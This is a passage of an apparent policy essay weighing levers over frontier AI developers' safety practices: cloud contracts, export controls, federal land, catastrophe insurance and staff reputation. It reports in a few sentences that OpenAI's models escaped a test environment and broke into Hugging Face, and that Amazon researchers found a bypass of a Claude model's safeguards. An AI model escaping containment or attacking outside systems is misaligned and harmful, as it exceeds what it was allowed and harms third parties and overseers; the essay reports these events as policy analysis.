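OpenAI probably depends on suppliers at least as much. It told investors in July that it planned to spend $856 billion on compute, up from about $600 billion in February (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Yet its own capital spending was only $46 million in one quarter (Dina 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), which suggests that it rents nearly all its hardware. Microsoft both supplies OpenAI and owns shares in it.

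Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no cloud company could cut off its computing power. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis where xAI trains its models, but buys the chips from Nvidia. A safety condition in cloud contracts would therefore bind Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or SpaceX, which both rent compute to Anthropic and compete with it.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on any one supplier. It spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using its own software to decide what runs where. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease equipment in data centres that partners run on its behalf, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. If the plan succeeds, access to any one cloud will be worth less to Anthropic as a reward.

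### Why a supplier may not want to refuse

Compute does well on most of the five-question test. Its suppliers are easy to identify, they can write safety terms into their contracts, and a developer would struggle to replace a large supplier quickly. Compute does much less well on the question of whether refusing to supply a developer would serve the supplier's own interest.

Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year and equal about 19 per cent of the signed business that Amazon's cloud division has yet to deliver. Amazon also bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares under an April agreement and holds $6.2 billion of older loans to it, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If Amazon stopped serving Anthropic, it would lose that revenue and reduce the value of its investment. It could also owe damages if its contract did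 not allow it to refuse service.

SpaceX has no such long commitment, so its position is easier to quantify. In mid-2026 PitchBook estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That cost is roughly S, the value of the benefit, because Anthropic could eventually replace the capacity. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the incentive to comply would be between $2.1 billion and $3.5 billion. Compliance cost $1.3 billion in the earlier hypothetical example, so the threat of losing the capacity would be enough to make complying worthwhile.

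But p would be 0.8 only if SpaceX usually gave up the rent when it found a breach, and Zinner reports that the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. If Anthropic expected to lose the capacity after only a quarter of breaches, the incentive would fall to between $0.45 billion and $0.75 billion. If Anthropic also saw a one-in-four chance that SpaceX would take the capacity back for some other reason, there would be no incentive left.

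That second risk is realistic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight" (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first. A cloud company that cut off a rival on safety grounds might really want the chips for itself, so an outside body should decide whether a breach has occurred.

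Suppliers may be more willing to refuse a developer when compute is scarce, because another customer will take the capacity. Scarcity is also when developers value access most. Early in 2026, Anthropic's usage was growing at a rate of 80 times a year when it had planned for 10, and it had to limit customers' use (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). A threat to withhold compute would have been powerful then, but it will be much weaker if the current building boom produces a glut.

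Suppliers would find it easier to withhold new funding than to cut off service to a paying customer. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing, partly conditional on revenue targets. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in increments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. These terms are already selective incentives, but they reward growth. Either company could also require an independent evaluator to approve Anthropic's testing before each payment. However, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could manage without the money, and the condition would matter more to a developer with less cash.

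### Cloud terms and customer checks

Cloud companies already reserve the right to stop serving customers who cause harm, and occasionally do so. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence, and a federal judge declined to order Amazon to resume. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance, but continued to serve the rest of the defence ministry. A cloud company could also withdraw only part of its service from an AI developer, for example by refusing capacity for the next training run while keeping the developer's existing products online.

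These cases concerned what customers did with a service, which journalists and the public could see. A cloud company has a harder time telling whether a developer has tested a model properly. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and co-authors, proposed that compute providers secure their infrastructure, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending service. Providers can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute it uses, without reading its data.

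Under this proposal, a provider could notice that a developer had started an unusually large training run and ask for proof that it had met the relevant standard. The provider would have to rely on someone else for that proof, since records of chip use do not show whether the developer tested for dangerous capabilities or ignored the results. The nuclear industry's insurer similarly relied on INPO's inspections. Anthropic spreads its work across several clouds, so each provider sees only part of the total. Providers would need to pool their records, probably through a government body.

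Heim and co-authors based their case study on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The rule would have given the government information about foreign developers but placed no requirements on American developers.

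In May 2026 Musk announced a much vaguer safety condition. SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and reserved the right to reclaim the compute if their AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release did not include the condition.

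A condition like this gives a developer little reason to change anything, because it does not specify how the developer must behave to keep the compute. SpaceX also has little need for the condition, since once the initial terms end in early 2027, it can cancel on 90 days' notice without giving a safety reason.

### Export licences as a reward

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods or technology to foreigners. Governments can attach conditions to licences, but many of those conditions have little to do with safety. One test is whether a developer could meet the condition by being more careful. More care would help a developer meet a requirement to protect model weights, but no amount of testing would lift a ban on sales to a particular country. Meeting an industrial condition, such as a requirement to buy American chips, can leave a model just as dangerous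 as before.

Many licensing schemes mix these aims. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have let approved companies ship advanced chips to data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. To qualify, companies would have had to meet security standards and keep most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

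The security part of the Diffusion rule is a better template for a safety reward. Each approval under it would have saved a company months of separate applications and cost the government very little. A similar scheme could give general export permission to developers that pass an agreed set of tests, and require other developers to apply separately for each model.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic

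In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to an AI model because of a weakness in its safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

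Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The next day the government barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both versions down for everyone.

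The two sides disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said Amodei refused to cooperate and the government acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios the government gave it 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

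The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos again, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and compute for the government's own research.

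The order was formally a foreign-policy instrument, but in practice it required a safety improvement, since Anthropic got its model back by strengthening a safeguard. It probably worked where the Pentagon's ultimatum had failed because complying was easy. Anthropic could build the filter within weeks, already let the government test models before release, and did not have to give up a principle. The company also had more at stake, because it had lost every customer for its newest model. The episode is weaker evidence on whether export controls could make a developer accept a year's delay.

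Amazon's part in it shows how a supplier can help without ever refusing service. Amazon had the skill to find the weakness and nothing obvious to lose by reporting it. Reports like this raise p, the chance that a breach has consequences. But Amazon also sells models that compete with Claude, so it has a reason to exaggerate what it finds.

The risk of punishing a careful developer, q, also looks high in this case. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The government can fairly reply that officials with early signs of a dangerous weakness cannot always wait for a full comparison. But Anthropic had no published standard to check its model against before release. Paubox quoted Christopher Padilla,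 a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, as saying the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Other developers seem to have noticed, or at least faced similar pressure. Later in June, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI also said the government's reviews were not sustainable. Since then, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would be based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works for, and how easy it is to use and find. If the government adopted such a scale and tied export permission to it, developers would know in advance what they had to do.

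### Public computers and federal land

Governments also provide compute, mainly to researchers, and can decide who gets it, but the amounts are too small to influence a leading developer. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, whereas SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents in full, has more than 220,000. Anthropic has promised to supply compute for government research, a reversal of the usual relationship. Public compute could still matter to university groups and small companies, and might support safety research that everyone can use.

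Land and power are more promising, because developers and their suppliers urgently need places to build. In January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which told the defence and energy departments to lease federal sites for large AI data centres. Private companies would pay for the buildings and own them. In return, according to Converge Digest, they had to control access to the sites, meet cybersecurity requirements and supply clean power. The order also required developers to help the government evaluate the national security implications of models developed there.

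The security and evaluation duties were real safety conditions, and the government would have been well placed to enforce them because it owned the land, could choose among applicants, and would have lost little by rejecting a careless one. The threat of losing a site would have been strongest before construction. Once a company had spent billions of dollars on a site, closing it would have wasted the investment and taken scarce computing capacity out of use, so the government would have needed smaller penalties for later breaches. A developer could also have avoided the conditions by building on private land.

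The order combined these duties with unrelated ones on clean energy, labour standards and American-made chips. On 23 July 2025 President Trump revoked it with his own order, printed in the Federal Register (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the repeal by objecting to "DEI and climate requirements", but the repeal also ended the security and evaluation duties.

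Trump's order offers large data-centre projects faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. Projects qualify mainly through their size or their importance to national security, and the order does not require developers to have their models evaluated. The government still has a valuable benefit that it can withhold, but it has dropped the safety conditions for receiving it. A future administration could restore the conditions in a separate order, so that a dispute over energy policy would be less likely to lead to their repeal.

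## Insurance terms

Insurers have a more direct reason than cloud companies or government agencies to care whether a developer is careful, because they pay for some of the damage a careless developer causes. They also have long experience of charging careless customers more. But they sell very little cover for the worst accidents frontier AI might cause, and the largest developers can manage without it.

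### How an insurer can reward care

When an insurer agrees to pay for a loss, the customer has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can limit it by charging riskier customers a higher premium or by setting a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer still pays. They can also inspect a customer's work and offer cover only if the customer takes certain precautions. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way when they log in. If a customer breaks the terms, the insurer can reject its claim or refuse to insure that customer at all.

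These tools sometimes do more than offset moral hazard. Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, cites a study of American motorists who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once the monitoring started.

A developer needs insurance against harm to others only if a court can make it pay for that harm. The Institute for Law & AI therefore warned California, in comments published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), that insurance probably won't work without liability.

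Liability has less effect on a judgment-proof company, meaning one with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Compulsory insurance can help, because the premium turns a loss the company could never pay in full into a cost it pays every year. But insurance helps only up to the policy's limit, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that damages for a million deaths would exhaust any plausible policy.

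### What a discount is worth beside a delay

Suppose a developer buys $2 billion of catastrophe cover at 10 per cent of the limit, or $200 million a year, and the insurer offers a 25 per cent discount to developers that follow a safety standard. The discount would be worth $50 million a year. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent.

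In the earlier example, following the standard cost a net $1.3 billion, including $1.2 billion in profit lost by releasing a model late. If that delay lasts 90 days, each day costs about $13.3 million, so the discount covers less than four days of delay. The table applies the compliance condition, again with p at 0.8 and q at 0.1.

| What the developer stands to lose | Value (S) | Incentive to comply | Does it cover $1.3 billion? |
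|---|---|---|---|
| A 25 per cent discount | $50 million | $35 million | No |
| A free policy | $200 million | $140 million | No |
| Permission to release new models for a year | $4.9 billion | $3.4 billion | Yes |

The insurer can justify a bigger discount only if the standard reduces expected claims by about as much as the discount. Taking $50 million off the premium would make sense if, for instance, the standard cut the yearly chance of a full $2 billion claim from 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The insurer also has no financial reason to reward a developer for preventing damage above the $2 billion limit, because it would not pay for that damage.

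A refusal to insure could have a far stronger effect if the law forbade developers to release a new model without insurance, as the last row assumes. The insurer's decision would then work much like a licence. The United States has no such law, and without one, the effect of a refusal depends on how much the developer needs the cover.

### Cover and exclusions in 2026

Most large insurers are preparing to cover less AI risk. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies in January. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader one, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged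 use" of AI. Cover has shrunk less than these approvals suggest, because some insurers only want the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Insurers also struggle to assess how their customers use AI and how dangerous the newest models are. In June the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to some of them.

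A few specialists sell AI cover. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Most of these products are for businesses that build or use AI applications, and the coverage limits are far smaller than the harm that safety standards for frontier developers aim to prevent.

AIUC combines its insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. An agent's maker has it tested against the standard, and the results help AIUC decide whether to insure it and at what price. This is a selective incentive for the maker of a particular agent, but it does not depend on how a frontier developer protects its model weights or decides when a model is ready for release. AIUC does have links to people who work on those questions. Trout,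 Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that one AIUC founder serves on the board of the evaluator METR, and that the other serves on the board of the Center for AI Safety and used to work at Anthropic.

Frontier developers have little insurance for their size. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

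Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Google, Microsoft and Meta already use captives for some risks. A captive can be a sensible way to organise a company's money, but it is unlikely to withhold cover to stop its parent from releasing a profitable model, because the parent controls it and bears its losses.

Developers also use contracts to reduce their need for insurance. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, although it accepts more responsibility for intellectual property claims. Such a cap does not bind people who never signed the contract, who would include most victims of a catastrophe.

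### Whether lawsuits make insurance more valuable

The number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137 per cent in 2024–25, according to figures CSIS took from the AI insurer Testudo. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are among those suing OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

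Lawsuits like these should make cover more valuable, because they make it more likely that a developer will have to pay. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no liability cap would have applied. If California wins, other developers may conclude that they too could face large claims for accidents during testing, before they have sold anything.

However, insurance may not help much against a state's lawsuit. California law forbids insurers to pay fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's unfair competition law. To the extent that the case against OpenAI relies on that law, a victory for the state would give developers a reason to be careful but no extra reason to buy insurance. This is partly good for safety, because an uninsurable penalty creates no moral hazard.

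New kinds of claim also make insurers more cautious. The US liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and Trout concludes from this that insurers need the law to change slowly and predictably. The organisation that writes standard US policy wording was drafting exclusions for AI agents before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack.

So lawsuits may make insurance both more valuable and harder to buy. This matters most to a marginal developer, which could not easily pay a large judgment and whose business customers often demand proof of ordinary liability and cyber insurance. By contrast, Anthropic, a leading developer, had enough money on hand in October to pay its copyright settlement more than 80 times over.

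### When insurance reduces harm

One argument for using insurers as regulators is that they have better information and incentives than governments. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* points out that government regulators are not paid for performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money when it misjudges a risk.

Trout tried to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries but not in others. His framework starts with how far companies fall short of the care they should take without insurance. If they are already careful enough, insurance will either change nothing or make things worse. If they are not, the result depends on whether insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the moral hazard they create. Suppose a company prevents 50 of every 100 accidents that would be worth preventing. Once insured, it becomes less careful and prevents only 40, but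 its insurer's inspections prevent another 25. The total rises to 65, so insurance has reduced harm overall.

In frontier AI, Trout finds several reasons why companies take too little care to avoid catastrophes:

- **The race for customers:** Buyers notice an unreliable product, so competition encourages developers to fix everyday faults. Preventing a rare disaster wins few sales.
- **Safety research that benefits rivals:** A developer pays the full cost of a discovery that its competitors can copy.
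- **A shared reputation:** As in the nuclear industry, each company would like the others to pay for protecting it.
- **Overconfidence:** The developer willing to move fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.
- **The hope of a rescue:** A government that considers the industry essential may pay for some of the damage.

Trout expected judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, to matter more than it did. He asked which companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta clearly could, but start-ups might go bankrupt. Anthropic was then among those start-ups, but it has since raised and earned so much that it could probably pay too. At least for damages of that size, this supports Trout's conclusion that a shortage of money to pay is not developers' main problem.

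The evidence that developers neglect catastrophes is thinner. Trout relies on press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests neglect but doesn't measure how much more care would be worth taking.

Trout thinks insurers are most likely to correct such problems when they have a few large customers and a lot of money at stake. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers do better because they understand the technology, and mutuals do better still because their policyholders own them and so benefit directly from fewer accidents. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution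 sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

### The case for a narrow mandate

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) predicts that very little of this potential will be realized by default. Insurers that notice their exposure to AI catastrophes will exclude them from coverage. The largest developers will insure themselves through captives, while smaller developers will pay very high prices or go without. Overconfident companies are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily.

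Trout therefore proposes a law requiring each of the few developers at the frontier to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and could not be a pure captive, meaning an insurer that covers only its parent company.

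Trout thinks a broader mandate with lower limits would achieve little, though insurers could supply it more easily. They would compete for customers, put modest effort into understanding the risk, and expect to learn the rest from claims, which is impossible with catastrophes. A $2 billion policy would expose an insurer to such a large loss that it would have to study the danger in advance.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much cover, since Trout expects them to stop well below $2 billion. He wants the developers to form a mutual insurer instead. It would return any surplus to its members, borrow engineers from them and pay for safety research they could all use. If the developers could not agree, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, which would cost developers more.

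AIUC, Trout's current employer, did not fund this research, and he finished it before joining. But a law requiring developers to buy catastrophe insurance could help the whole AI insurance business, so AIUC has an interest in the conclusion.

The mandate would help with free-riding because every frontier developer would have to pay, and none could undercut the others by going uninsured. But the premium alone would be a weak incentive, since $200 million a year is only about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage excessive activity. At this price, though, most of the pressure would have to come from the conditions of cover and the threat of losing it.

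A mutual might struggle to carry out that threat. Its owners would be competitors, so a developer facing refusal could plausibly complain that its rivals wanted it out of the market. Trout notes that US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but still prohibits boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It would need published conditions and outside inspectors to keep q low. With only five or six members, it would also spread losses much less effectively than an insurer with thousands of customers.

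### What cyber insurance did and failed to do

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think that enthusiasts claim too much for insurance. They argue that insurers mostly limit the extra losses that insurance itself encourages. A deductible, for example, may make a company more careful than it would be with full cover, but still less careful than if it were uninsured. Competition also discourages insurers from doing more, because if one pays to make a customer safer, another can offer that customer a lower premium and benefit from the reduced risk. Abraham and Schwarcz accept, however, that specialist insurers can be effective. A single mutual would also avoid the problem of competition, since no other insurer could take its customers.

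*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws a more specific warning from cyber insurance. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades, with little success in making their customers more secure. They lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

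Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which missed important details such as how a company had set up its encryption. More thorough inspections would have annoyed customers, who could go elsewhere. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry. Companies that spent more on security often paid no less, so p was barely above q in the compliance condition.

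Insurers sometimes found it cheaper to reduce a customer's liability than to reduce the risk. They supplied lawyers to manage the response to an attack, and some of those lawyers discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the findings came up in court. This also kept insurers from learning which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff fear the same could happen with AI, and would prefer that governments require companies to report incidents, as California's SB 53 does.

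Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on a few basic requirements. AI may also be easier to examine than a nuclear plant, because an insurer can pay experts to attack a model and observe the results. Trout adds that cyber insurance stayed profitable through large attacks such as NotPetya in 2017, so insurers must have priced the risk reasonably well overall.

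But profitability is poor evidence that an insurer makes its customers safer, because it can make money by charging every customer enough and excluding the largest losses, as cyber insurers do. Testing a model by attacking it also reveals little about the security of its weights or what the developer does with unreleased systems. Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism applies most strongly to the small AI policies now on sale. It is less damaging to Trout's mutual, which would have few customers and could insist on access to their internal operations. Both sides agree that companies should have to disclose more about their safeguards and incidents.

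### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they could not get affordable insurance for harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry liability insurance, limited how much they could owe after an accident, and promised government money on top of the private cover. It also made the operator's insurance pay for the damage no matter which company was at fault, so that victims would not have to sue many suppliers. Insurers pooled their capital to provide the cover through what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

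In 1975 Congress added a second layer of coverage, which reactor operators pay for. If an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute. The first layer is now $500 million per site. The second adds roughly $160 million for each of more than 90 reactors, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

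American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge where it finds problems. Its surcharges tend to match the findings of the federal regulator and the industry's own inspectors, which suggests that it can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Its members also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while an earlier government report had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data showed that the insurers were closer, although their premiums may have been high partly because insurers usually charge more for unfamiliar risks.

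The effect on safety is less clear. ANI's insurers covered Three Mile Island before the 1979 accident. The 1975 law had given every operator a financial stake in the others' plants, yet the operators founded INPO only after the accident. Trout suggests that a bill due only after a disaster is easier to ignore than a premium due every year. That is a reason for an AI mutual to collect money in advance.

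CSIS doubts that the Act's approach would transfer well to AI. A reactor accident is a single event with an obvious source, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses across thousands of businesses, and investigators might struggle to establish which model was responsible. This is a strong objection to copying the Act for everyday AI failures, but a weaker one to a mandate like Trout's, which would cover only a few developers and a short list of catastrophes. The law would still need a way to decide when a catastrophe had occurred and whose policy should pay.

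The Price-Anderson Act also depended on federal licensing, because a utility could not keep its licence without insurance. For an insurer's refusal of cover to have the same force in AI, Congress would have to authorize an agency to stop uninsured developers from releasing their models.

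## Recruitment, customers and reputation

Engineers can turn down a job and customers can cancel a subscription without anyone's permission, whereas an insurer could stop a release only if the law required insurance. Developers want to attract both engineers and customers, so a reputation for safety is worth money to them. But it is hard to deny a careless developer that reputation, because few of the people whose opinions form it know what happens inside the company.

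### How much of a reputation belongs to one developer

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described widespread alarm both inside and outside the leading companies after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each developer therefore shares part of its reputation with its rivals, as in the nuclear industry. In the compliance condition, C already includes the benefit of protecting this shared reputation.

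A single developer can earn credit for being careful, but only if outsiders can tell it apart from the others. Suppose the goodwill of staff and customers would be worth an extra $1 billion a year to a developer they believed to be careful. If they recognise a careless developer as careless 40 per cent of the time and mistake a careful one for careless 30 per cent of the time, the incentive to comply is only $100 million a year. If they judge every developer by the industry's latest scandal, they are as likely to doubt a careful developer as a careless one, and the incentive disappears.

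### What workers give up for a responsible employer

Two sets of field experiments suggest that workers value a responsible employer. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people for short online jobs and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment. On Elance, a site for freelancers, those who got the message asked for 44 per cent less for the same job. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do very small tasks for small sums, the message barely changed what the average worker would accept, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

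For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real company and advertised data-entry work in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 job seekers responded. Raising the offered wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased applications by about 32 per cent, and describing the company as socially responsible increased them by 24 per cent. The workers this description attracted were also more productive and accurate, which cut the cost of each unit of work by roughly a quarter. Hedblom and colleagues estimated that a company with 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility, or about $2,400 per worker, and break even.

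AI researchers earn far more, so the sums for a frontier developer would be larger. Suppose a developer pays 500 researchers an average of $2 million a year, or $1 billion in total. If they would all accept 44 per cent less to work for a careful employer, the developer would save $440 million by being careful. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the incentive would be $308 million, less than a quarter of the $1.3 billion that compliance cost in the earlier example. Savings on pay may understate the incentive, however, because a developer that cannot attract the best researchers could also fall behind its rivals.

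Data entry is very different from frontier research, and the workers in these experiments were responding to a message, not to the employer's observed conduct. A company could send the same message without following any standard. Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers also suggests that they read the message mainly as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. An AI researcher who wants fair treatment could find it at a developer that neglects dangerous-capability tests. Corporate social responsibility does not always improve conduct at work either. According to Hedblom and colleagues, List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found that it led some employees to misbehave.

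### Why researchers change employers

Several researchers who left OpenAI gave safety as a reason. When Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by The Next Web. He then joined Anthropic. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got only 1 or 2 per cent. Recruits who had joined because of the promise could not have checked in advance whether OpenAI would keep it.

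Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AI risks it published. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 with a similar complaint about pressure to promote the company. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, later moved to Anthropic, according to TechBriefly (2026).

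Figures on wider staff movements also favour Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. But Google DeepMind kept 78 per cent, though it made safety much less central to its appeal. Anthropic was also smaller and growing very fast, with more new posts to fill and shares that were likely to rise. Its reputation for safety probably helped, but these figures don't show how much.

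Other moves have little to do with safety. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August 2024, then left Anthropic within six months to join the start-up Thinking Machines. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that several key employees of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI in January 2026. Researchers also care about computing power, colleagues and money, and the leading developers have the most of all three.

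### Whether staff can withhold their labour

Employees do well on most of the five-question test. They control their own labour, can lawfully quit, and know much more about a developer's testing than any customer does. The best are hard to replace. Employees do less well on self-interest, because someone who resigns in protest gives up pay and perhaps unvested shares, while everyone shares the benefit if the protest works. Employees therefore have a free-riding problem of their own.

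OpenAI's staff once acted together successfully. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. Within days he was back, and three directors who had focused on the safety of very advanced AI were off the board. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined in and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many employees also owned shares that the crisis could have made worthless. A few researchers who object to a rushed safety test have none of these advantages. OpenAI's staff also used their power against the directors most concerned with safety.

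Since then, employees have mostly written letters. In early 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist the military's demands for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI still made its own deal with the Pentagon.

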